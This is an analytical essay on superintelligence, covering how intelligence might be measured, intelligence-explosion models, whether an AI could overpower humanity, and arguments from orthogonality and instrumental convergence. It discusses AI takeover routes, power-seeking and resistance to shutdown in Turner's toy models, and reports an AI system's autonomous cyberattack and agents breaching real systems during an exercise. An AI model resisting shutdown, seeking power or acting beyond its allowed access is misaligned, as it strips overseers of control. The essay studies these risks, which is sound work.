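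Nobody can compute the real score, even with faster computers. To find K(μ), we would have to find the shortest program that generates the environment. If we ran all the short programs to see which ones work, some would still be running after a million years. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. A shorter program that is still running might eventually generate the environment, so we can never be sure that we have found the shortest.

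The weights also make it hard to use the formula to compare machines with people. A program that simulates a diplomatic negotiation would be many thousands of bits long, so its weight would be close to zero, and skill at that negotiation would hardly affect the score. Genewein and colleagues suggest limiting the tasks to those of present or future human interest, which would help, but someone would have to decide which tasks qualify. They don't apply the formula literally, but use it to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum, with today's systems far below a theoretical maximum that increasingly powerful ASIs could approach but never reach.

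In principle, the formula defines "smarter than all humans combined" exactly, as scoring higher than humanity. But an agent takes one action at a time, so to score humanity we would first have to specify how eight billion people agree on a move. Humanity would score differently at chess if everyone voted on each move than if the world champion chose them all. The formula also doesn't limit how long an agent thinks between moves, so making a system a thousand times faster wouldn't raise its score unless the environment included a clock.

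### Perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that companies can compute: how well a model predicts data. Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques draw on the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that tracking how well models predict is therefore the key to understanding progress. Pachocki also wants companies to use the measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

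Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen before. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, take the probability the model gave it before it appeared, and then take the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The average of these values is the log-perplexity, measured in nats per token because the logarithm is natural. For example, if a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, the negative logarithms are about 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average is 1.03. Most of that comes from the 10% token. Perplexity is e raised to the average, here about 2.8, which means that the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens.

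OpenAI tested its models on code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of training. Aubard (2026) reports the approximate main scores in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*. The last two columns of this table are calculated from those scores.

| Model | Log-perplexity (nats per token) | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
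| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Unnamed model with results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Pachocki's extrapolation | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The differences look small, but the recent ones came quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for the evaluator METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

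According to Aubard, Pachocki doesn't know what a model scoring 0.68 to 0.70 would be able to do. He also concedes that companies cannot easily compare scores from different texts, and that the measure leaves out what a model gains by reasoning before it answers. The lowest possible score is also unknown, though it must be above zero because some choices in code, such as variable names, are partly arbitrary. A model that goes from 0.80 to 0.76 has covered 40% of the remaining distance if the lowest possible score is 0.70, but only 8% if it is 0.30.

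The omission of reasoning seems the most serious of these limits. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that, in OpenAI's own data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity despite being released almost three years apart. Perplexity alone would suggest that OpenAI achieved very little in those years, but it had taught its models to reason at length and greatly improved their training after the prediction stage.

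Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to measure how much perplexity misses. It compares the perplexity of 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The best downloadable models gained about 13.3 points a year on the index. Among models with the same perplexity, newer ones still gained 6.9 points a year, or about half as much, with a wide uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. OpenAI's models may behave differently. Ivanov also notes that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, but there would be no limit on how capable it could be.

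Critics have also questioned whether the recent acceleration is real. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI, suspects an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect scores calculated per token, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. Recent models also train on more code, which might raise their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov's results count against this last explanation, since they were similar for code, web pages and other text. Two broader indexes of capability, however, show no such break in the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers to explain the discrepancy, that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. If so, a model could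 become much better at predicting the next token without improving as much at work that takes thousands of tokens.

Even a perfect version of this measure could not be used to determine whether a machine was smarter than all humans combined. It compares models with one another, and OpenAI published no human score. A human score would mean little anyway, because a brilliant engineer would not necessarily be good at assigning probabilities to fragments of OpenAI's code.

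### Does intelligence have a single scale?

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for a number at all. Brock (2026) argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He notes that Legg and Hutter themselves collected some 70 definitions from experts, and that no two fully agreed. He also quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who in 1923 defended the new intelligence tests by defining intelligence as whatever the tests test.

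This objection is strong against claims like "ten times smarter than a human". An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, explains that calling progress steady or accelerating requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Saying that one thing is twice another also requires a true zero. Two degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one degree, because zero on that scale is only the freezing point of water. A test score has a zero, but getting twice as many programming questions right does not make someone twice as good a programmer.

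The objection is much weaker if "smarter" means "better than people at everything". A machine that beats the best human group at every task ranks higher however we weight the tasks, so we don't need a common scale. We need one only when the machine is better at some tasks and worse at others, because then we have to decide how much, for example, proving theorems counts relative to running meetings.

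Today's systems are in that position because of how companies train them and what they choose to work on, as well as which tasks are hard for machines. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki writes that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. For example, a computer can check a proof but can't easily check whether a manager handled a dispute well. Pachocki also writes that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematical research in particular, but has prioritized automating AI and alignment research.

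Pachocki accepts that machine intelligence is "not directly comparable to human intelligence", but argues that this matters less than it seems, because an AI does not have to match or exceed every human ability to be very useful or very dangerous. It "just needs to surpass enough of them". This seems right. An AI that could break into almost any computer would be dangerous even if it could not write a decent novel, and weakness at one task does not guarantee weakness at another.

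But the reply also makes the claim harder to test, because Pachocki doesn't specify which abilities would be enough, and the answer must depend on the danger in question. The reply no longer relies on the popular phrase "smarter than all humans combined". If an AI can be very dangerous without being smarter than all humans combined, showing that it isn't that smart doesn't show that it is safe.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

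The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere. In September 2026, OpenAI's computer-checked proof showed that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's article *Why would you ruin your career?* that month.

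On this one task, the agents have a good claim to pass the individual reading. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution since 2000, and no mathematician had published one. There is some doubt about the claim, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. But the individual reading requires the system to be better at every task, and a proof about fluids doesn't show whether the same agents could run a hospital ward or negotiate a treaty.

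The group reading is harder to judge. The agents worked for a total of 880,000 hours, which equals about 440 years of full-time human work if an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a mathematician's, which is only a guess. In Genewein and colleagues' test, 20,000 experts would put in about 200,000 years of work over a decade. The agents easily met the speed requirement, since 88 hours is about a thousandth of ten years. But nobody has put that many well-coordinated mathematicians on the problem for a decade, and they might have solved it. Even if they had failed, the agents would have outperformed them on only one problem, and an ASI must do so on virtually all problems. Genewein and colleagues mention the proof as an example of what today's AI can do at great expense, and don't suggest that the system behind it was an ASI.

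The agents probably would not have passed the human obsolescence test, even in this area of mathematics. In November 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with heavy help from AI, that a fluid can blow up with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported that month. This is a stronger result than the one OpenAI's agents reached in September, because having no force is a special case of having a smooth one. The comparison is far from ideal, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had two more months and may have used better models, but it suggests that people still had something to add.

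Measured by total work, the agents fell far short of all humans combined. There were about 800,000 people for each agent, so even allowing for sleep, each agent would have had to do as much thinking as half a million people to match humanity. But almost none of the human thinking in those 88 hours was about fluid flow, so humanity's lead in total work didn't affect who solved the problem.

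## Whether a superintelligent system could overpower humanity

The case for existential risk depends on the premise that a superintelligence could overpower humanity if it opposed us. This would mean gaining so much control that people could no longer stop the system or undo what it did, whether or not anyone died. The premise is separate from the question of why a system might oppose people, and it could be true even if no system ever did.

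Whether a superintelligent system could overpower humanity depends on whether its greater ability could make up for a weak starting position. A system that outperforms huge teams of experts at virtually every task should also be better at strategy. But a chess champion who starts with only a king cannot beat a beginner with a full set of pieces, and people would start with nearly all the resources, including the money, the factories, the armies and the switches on the data centres.

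### The comparison with other species

Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people do with their forests. The usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. If that is right, a system that exceeded human intelligence by a similar margin might gain as much control over people as people have over chimpanzees.

This explanation doesn't account for the more than a hundred thousand years when people had brains much like today's but weren't much more powerful than other large animals. Farming, writing and industry changed that within about ten thousand years, which is probably too fast for better brains to be the cause. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people owe their power to technology rather than intelligence, and that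 we should worry about AI's power, meaning its ability to modify its environment.

This weakens the comparison but doesn't refute it. Chimpanzees had just as long and built almost no technology, so human intelligence was apparently necessary for what people achieved, even if it was not enough. Progress was slow partly because each person had to learn almost everything afresh and could pass on only some of it. Genewein and colleagues think AI systems could develop a culture much faster, because they can share what they learn without having to put it into speech or writing.

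### Advantages and limits of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list other advantages of digital minds, besides faster thinking and easy copying, that grow with computing power. Today's models can take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. A system could move from one computer to another, perhaps while running, and its owners can pause it, back it up and restore it.

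Copies of one model can also pool their experience. Learning changes a model's weights, and a program can average the changes from many copies. If a thousand copies each spent a day on a different negotiation, every copy could in principle finish the day having learned from all thousand. Human diplomats would take much longer to share even a fraction of what they had learned. However, the method does not always work, because a record of another copy's decisions may not contain enough information to learn how to make them.

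The Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. That ratio is a poor guide to speed of thought, because transistors must switch an enormous number of times for a model to produce a single word. The institute's example of AlphaGo Zero is better evidence. The system started with no knowledge of Go and within three days played better than any person, without studying any human games. But Go is unusually easy to learn this way, since a computer can play millions of games against itself and immediately determine who won.

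Digital minds would have some weaknesses in a conflict. They use far more energy than brains for comparable work, and the largest ones need specialised chips, most of which are in data centres that people can disconnect. Identical copies also share the same faults, so a trick that fools one may fool them all.

Physics and mathematics impose further limits. Light takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the world. In that time, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed could do as much thinking as a person does in eleven minutes, so distant copies of it would experience long delays when communicating. Some calculations would take too long on any computer, and nobody can predict the weather far ahead from imperfect measurements. Building things and testing drugs on living patients also take time and energy.

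These limits rule out an all-powerful machine, but people face them too. A general can win a war by planning better than the enemy, without being able to predict the weather a year ahead. The most important of these limits is the need to build and test things in the physical world, because it gives people time to notice what a system is doing.

### The intelligence explosion, step by step

If I. J. Good's four-step argument for an intelligence explosion is right, a system could become overwhelmingly capable before people had time to respond.

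1. AI systems become about as good at AI research as the people who do it now.
2. Their owners run many copies, so research goes faster than people alone could manage.
3. The research produces systems that are better researchers or cost less to run.
4. The new systems make the next improvement sooner than the old ones could have, and this repeats until AI is far beyond human ability.

This loop is called recursive self-improvement. A system could improve itself by rewriting its own code, but Genewein and colleagues point out that AI can also produce better training data, as AlphaZero did by learning chess from games against itself. Groups of systems can also divide up work and use the resources they save to grow. Humans benefit from dividing work in a similar way. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for food. Weak versions of the loop are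 already running, with people still doing much of the work.

The fourth step is the doubtful one, because the next improvement may be harder than the last. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* expresses this as a fraction:

Rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. How fast the system improves depends on the balance between them. In a simple model, the first doubling of an AI's research ability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. The table shows the results for four assumptions about how much work each new doubling takes.

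| Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 2 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | 3.8 years |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | 113 years |

In the first two rows, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and ability in the model reaches infinity after two years in the first row and four in the second. This is hyperbolic growth, which is what "singularity" literally means. In the third row, ability grows exponentially, and in the fourth, progress keeps slowing. The border is at "twice as much" work because each doubling of ability also doubles the speed of research. If the work grows faster than the speed, self-improvement continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

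Waiting for experiments changes the result even if ideas get no harder to find. Suppose every doubling includes 3 months of experiments that no amount of thinking can shorten. The first row then becomes 12, 7.5, 5.3 and 4.1 months, and ten doublings take four years instead of two, which is still very fast. But if the experiments start at 3 months and take 50% longer each round, the tenth round involves almost ten years of waiting.

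Bostrom's example, which resembles the first row, begins with developers who could double the system's intelligence in 18 months on their own. The system then contributes as much as they do, and more as it improves. Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that intelligence in this example doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something must slow the process down first. The main disagreement is about whether that would happen just above human ability or far beyond it.

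### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumptions about how their intelligence would grow. He argues that such growth would be extraordinary, and that growth that looks explosive often levels off. A famous 1960 model implied that the world's population would be infinite by 2026, but in 2026 it is about eight billion.

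Research also tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, because the problems themselves get harder.

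Genewein and colleagues use almost the same figure to argue the opposite. Training more human researchers takes years and is expensive, but at the current growth in effective computing power, a company could run eighteen times as many artificial researchers for the same money after little more than a year. The simple model also supports their argument. There were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold increase in work means that each doubling took about 14% more work than the one before. With that 14% included, the model reaches infinity after 28 months instead of 24.

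That result assumes that every doubling makes research twice as fast, which Thorstad also disputes. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvement. If research ability likewise rose from 10 to 11 to 12 with each doubling of computing power, the gains would be 10% and then 9%. These are smaller than the 14% growth in the work, so the explosion would never start.

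This is Thorstad's best argument, but the evidence for it depends on how researchers measure improvement. On the chess rating scale, for instance, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds. More computing power also allows more copies of an AI to run, even if it makes none of them cleverer. But doubling the number of researchers seldom doubles the number of discoveries, and nobody has reliably measured how much extra research a company gets from doubling its AI labour. Without that measurement, nobody can tell from the model which row of the table describes AI.

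Thorstad's simpler argument is that bottlenecks would limit an intelligence explosion. If a process spends a tenth of its time on a step that nobody can speed up, making everything else instantaneous makes the whole process only ten times faster. An explosion that continued for many doublings would have to overcome every such bottleneck. This is a strong reason to doubt unlimited growth, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year. Thorstad is disputing the claim that machines will become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, and a system might need much less intelligence than that to be dangerous.

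Thorstad is also right that Bostrom misread the history of computer chips. Bostrom assumed that constant effort had produced the steady doubling, but the effort had risen eighteenfold. Together, the objections make an intelligence explosion within days or weeks look unlikely, but they are much weaker against one that takes several years.

### AI's share of AI research in 2026

OpenAI has begun to publish figures on how much of its own research AI does. According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. Before June, its agents had run for fewer hours than its people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the research department's median use of the company's coding agent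 was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

These figures measure how long the agents ran, which is a poor measure of how much they discovered. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of combined running time across all the agents, including those that other agents started. If ten agents each spend an hour on the same dead end, that counts as ten hours. People still choose the priorities, evaluate the results and step in when a task goes wrong.

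OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes the agents' performance as uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs finished models. Even if agents could do 46% of all research work instantly, the remaining 54% would take as long as before, so research would be less than twice as fast.

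In a runaway process, each generation of AI would have to shorten the wait for the next, even if the company had the same staff and chips. AI companies keep buying more chips, so faster progress may just reflect more spending. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's use in research. That is better evidence of a feedback loop, but one doubling in speed could be the start of a runaway process or a single gain that then levels off.

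The figures do make self-improvement look less remote than it did. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the AI community was "nowhere close" to it. A year later, OpenAI was measuring its progress towards it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company wants all AI companies to be required to disclose such progress, and that it says it does not know how to achieve full self-improvement safely. People can also deliberately slow self-improvement while they control the computers. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards.

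### Decisive strategic advantage

The speed of an intelligence explosion matters because it determines how far ahead the leader gets. Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its holder take control of the world. Taking control would create what he calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the top.

In the simple model, a small head start can become such a lead. Suppose two projects are identical except that one started six months earlier. If ability doubles every 12 months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival, which is useful but far from enough to control the world. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader completes its tenth doubling just before the end of the second year. By then the rival has completed only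 about two, so the leader is roughly 256 times as capable.

Thorstad therefore argues that anyone who expects slower growth needs a stronger argument that a system could take over, because rivals would have time to catch up and governments would have time to learn and react. This is correct about a takeover by one system. But people might still lose control to a group of systems if different companies built several that were all far more capable than people, even though no single system would dominate.

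A superintelligent system could use its abilities to gain power in ways that people and companies already do. It could earn money and pay people to work for it, or win political allies by persuasion. It could also develop better technology than its opponents have, or gain control of computer systems that others rely on. Each kind of power helps in getting the others.

Thorstad objects that listing such abilities is far from showing that an AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of one, so the ability to cause a financial crash or misfire some weapons is not enough. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that extinction would be easy to cause. It applies less well to disempowerment, because a hostile system, unlike a bomb, could keep acting against the survivors as they tried to rebuild.

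Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a system could overpower humanity through persuasion. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Even if that is right, a system with money could pay people to help it, which would make helping in their interest.

### Power and the slow spread of technology

*AI as Normal Technology* argues more broadly that inventing a capable system does not give it power. Developers have to build products from it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change, and there is a limit to how fast each of these can happen. Electric generators took almost 40 years to produce large gains in productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of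 working hours.

Progress is even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar loop, because a crash on a real road can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to gain responsibility in the same gradual way. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. In their 2025 guide, they add that an AI cannot overcome these barriers by improving its own design.

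This is a good account of how people adopt tools, and it suggests that a sudden transformation of the economy is unlikely. Its weakness is that it assumes the future will resemble the past. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but calls it a "non sequitur" to conclude that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

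The account also fits a hostile system less well than a helpful one, because a hostile system can do harm without people adopting it. Fortune (2026) reported that one of OpenAI's systems had launched an autonomous cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had paused some training in response. The attack did not depend on adoption, but it fell far short of taking over the world, and people were still able to stop the training.

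Slow adoption also protects people only while it lasts. If a system behaves well for twenty years, people may gradually give it control of power grids, banks and armies because it runs them better. It would then have most of what it needed to overpower humanity, without having fought for it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that good organisations never give one system that much control. They recommend monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs for its task. Those measures would help a great deal if companies kept paying for them even when rivals saved money by skipping them.

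### Defence by other AI systems

People could use AI to defend themselves against a hostile superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. They think that giving both sides powerful AI often favours the defenders in computer security, who can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers find them. Genewein and colleagues mention a recent case in which AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs. Defenders can also examine the inside of a suspect AI system, which cannot easily do the same to them.

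Defenders would usually have the advantage in computing power as well. If a rogue system ran on 1% of the world's AI chips and people controlled the rest, people could run 99 equally capable defenders for every attacker. This would be a serious obstacle even for a very intelligent system.

However, this defence works only if the other AI systems stay on people's side. Companies often run many copies of the same model, so a fault that turned one copy against people might turn the defenders too. The claim about people working with AI has a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a chess player paired with a computer can hardly do better than follow its advice. If the same became true of strategy, people would depend on AI advice they could not judge.

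The balance would also depend on the kind of attack, since installing a software patch takes much less time than protecting a population against a new disease. The defenders must also be roughly as capable as the attacker. With a steady 12-month doubling time, a defending system six months behind would be a serious opponent, but in the explosive version of the model it would be hundreds of times less capable than the attacker by the time people needed it.

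A superintelligence that meets Genewein and colleagues' demanding definition would therefore probably overpower humanity if it had wide access to computers and money and no rival close to it in ability. It might well fail if it had little access, few chips, and several equally capable systems working against it.

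## Why such a system might seek to harm or dominate people

A system able to overpower humanity would be dangerous only if something led it to try. The usual argument that something might does not depend on machines coming to resent people. It treats harm to people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, and it has four premises:

1. Intelligence does not fix goals. A highly capable system could aim at almost anything.
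2. Training may instil goals that nobody chose.
3. Many different goals favour the same means, such as gaining resources, staying in operation and avoiding interference.
4. People can stand in the way, because they use resources the system could use, and they can switch it off or retrain it.

If all four are true, a superintelligent system might have a reason to harm or dominate people, whatever its ultimate goal. It would not need to hate anyone, just as a construction company can kill frogs by draining a pond without hating them. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as saying that to such a system you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

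The argument also assumes that the system has goals. Gallow notes that plenty of technology performs tasks without wanting anything, and asks why smart technology should be different. But a system can have a goal in the relevant sense without wanting anything. A chess engine has the goal of checkmate in the sense that its moves lead there whatever its opponent does. Companies build agents to pursue goals in this way, since a customer who asks one to book a flight wants it to try another airline when the first is full. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks a superintelligence would very likely behave this way too, which seems right for agents. However, an agent's goal may last only as long as its task, and the argument is much more worrying for goals that last for years.

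People seldom reject the argument because they care less about preventing extinction. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast capability would arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, but the finding fits the four premises, since the most disputed ones concern what training and planning produce, which evidence can inform.

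### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues as an end in itself. Bostrom's examples include counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible.

Chess programs show how a system's ability could vary independently of its goal. Weak and strong programs have the same goal and differ only in how well they achieve it. A programmer could reverse the scoring in the strongest program so that it tried to lose, and its skill at looking ahead would then make it extremely good at losing.

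The thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend this modest claim and then proceed as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The criticism is fair, since an outcome can be possible but too unlikely to plan for. The thesis does remove one reason for comfort, the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be bound to be good. Any estimate of how likely bad goals are has to come from the premise about training.

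### Two senses of intelligence

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the case for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. General intelligence is the kind people have, which includes the ability to think about one's goals and change them. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding the means to a goal that someone else has supplied. Müller and Cannon accept that a superintelligence with general intelligence would be out of human control, and that instrumental intelligence can go with any goal. But they deny that these two claims together establish a risk, because each is about a different kind of intelligence.

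Müller and Cannon then try using one sense of intelligence throughout the argument. If the system has general intelligence, it should be able to do what people do, and a person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing, and stop. If the system has only instrumental intelligence, they doubt that it would be dangerous. AlphaGo is superhuman at finding good moves, but it knows nothing about the world outside the game, and they ask how such a program could ever act beyond it.

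People need some standard to judge their goals by, which is a problem for Müller and Cannon's point about reflection. A woman who gives up a career because it keeps her from her children already cares about them. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips could reflect for a century and find nothing to weigh against that goal. Their point is stronger if the system has many goals, as a system trained on human writing probably would. Reflection might then change its priorities a great deal, but nobody could be sure in which direction, and the system might abandon good goals as well as bad ones.

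Their doubt that a system could act outside its assigned task without also reconsidering its goals has held up less well. Language-model agents can act on anything they can reach through text or code, and in 2026 some of them entered real companies' computer systems during an exercise that was supposed to be closed. They did not have to question the purpose of the exercise to do so. A system can therefore have wide practical abilities without using them to reconsider its goals, which is all the argument requires.

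### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. If they are correct, a superintelligence might discover moral facts as it discovers facts about physics, and then behave better than people do, so more intelligent systems would be less dangerous.

Moral realism is not enough for this, because the system must also care about the moral truths it discovers. Some philosophers, called motivational internalists, think that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without some motive to avoid it. Others point to people who know they are doing wrong and are not bothered. Even if the internalists are right, a stronger motive may outweigh a slight one, as when people break promises they believe they should keep.

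The moral facts might also be unwelcome. Müller and Cannon mention that ending the human species might be the most ethical course, and say that in that case we should probably not call it a risk. Moral realism gives some grounds for hope, but it would be reckless to assume that a disputed theory of ethics and a disputed theory of motivation are both true, and that the result would favour humanity.

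### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things as means to those goals. Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence and listed five such things: survival, keeping their present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

Suppose a system's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. If people switch it off or retrain it to write poetry, it will stop calculating digits. A better program, faster chips and more electricity would all produce more digits. The goal therefore gives the system a reason to resist people's decisions and compete with them for electricity, even though it does not mention people.

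*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites an older example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. One weakness of the example is that a proof has an end point, and once somebody has checked it, extra computers are of little use. Calculating digits of pi never ends, so that goal would give a machine a much stronger reason to keep gathering resources.

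### A toy case

Turner and colleagues tried to replace such examples with mathematics. In a much simplified version of their result, a system gets one outcome if it accepts shutdown and can choose among three others if it stays on. Nobody knows its goal, so we draw the value it gives to each outcome independently from the same distribution. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to have the highest value. Three of them are available only by staying on, so staying on is best with probability 3/4.

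There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. Shutdown has the highest value in six of them, and one of the other outcomes has it in the remaining 18.

The full proof uses a similar idea. If a set of values makes shutdown best, swapping the value of shutdown with that of an outcome the system can reach by staying on makes staying on best. So every goal that favours shutdown has at least one rearranged version that favours staying on. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" goals favour staying on.

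Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it roughly by how good the best available outcome is on average. If the values of outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a system with one available outcome can expect 0.5, while a system that can pick the better of two can expect about 0.67. Having more options is therefore useful on average, even before the goal is known. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player who runs into a ghost gets one outcome, "game over", while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands. Most possible scoring rules therefore favour staying alive, even though most are very different from the game's real one. They concluded that systems that pick the best available outcome would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

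The result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* applies to perfect decision-makers in small, fully known worlds, and no real AI is one. Its sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), largely removes the requirement of perfection. It extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing a system's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. So pointing out that real systems make mistakes is not enough to dismiss the result. It matters more whether real choices resemble the toy case and whether real goals resemble random ones.

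### Gallow's criticism

Gallow also assumes that a system's goals are random, and shows that much less follows from this than Bostrom thought. In a single choice between two acts, random goals are as likely to favour one as the other, provided that high and low values are equally likely. The toy case gives a different result because the system itself chooses among the three outcomes if it stays on. If chance picks the outcome instead, staying on is worth the average of the three values, which is as likely to be below the value of shutdown as above it.

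| Outcomes available after staying on | Chance that staying on is best if the system picks the outcome | Chance that staying on is best if luck picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 50% |
| 99 | 99% | 50% |

The effect therefore comes entirely from the system's control over what happens later. Gallow accepts that random goals create a bias towards choices that lead to more choices. He finds two other biases, towards acts that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present goals. In a simple case, a system can choose between two outcomes if it keeps its goals, but gets a fixed third outcome if it changes them. Keeping them is best two times out of three.

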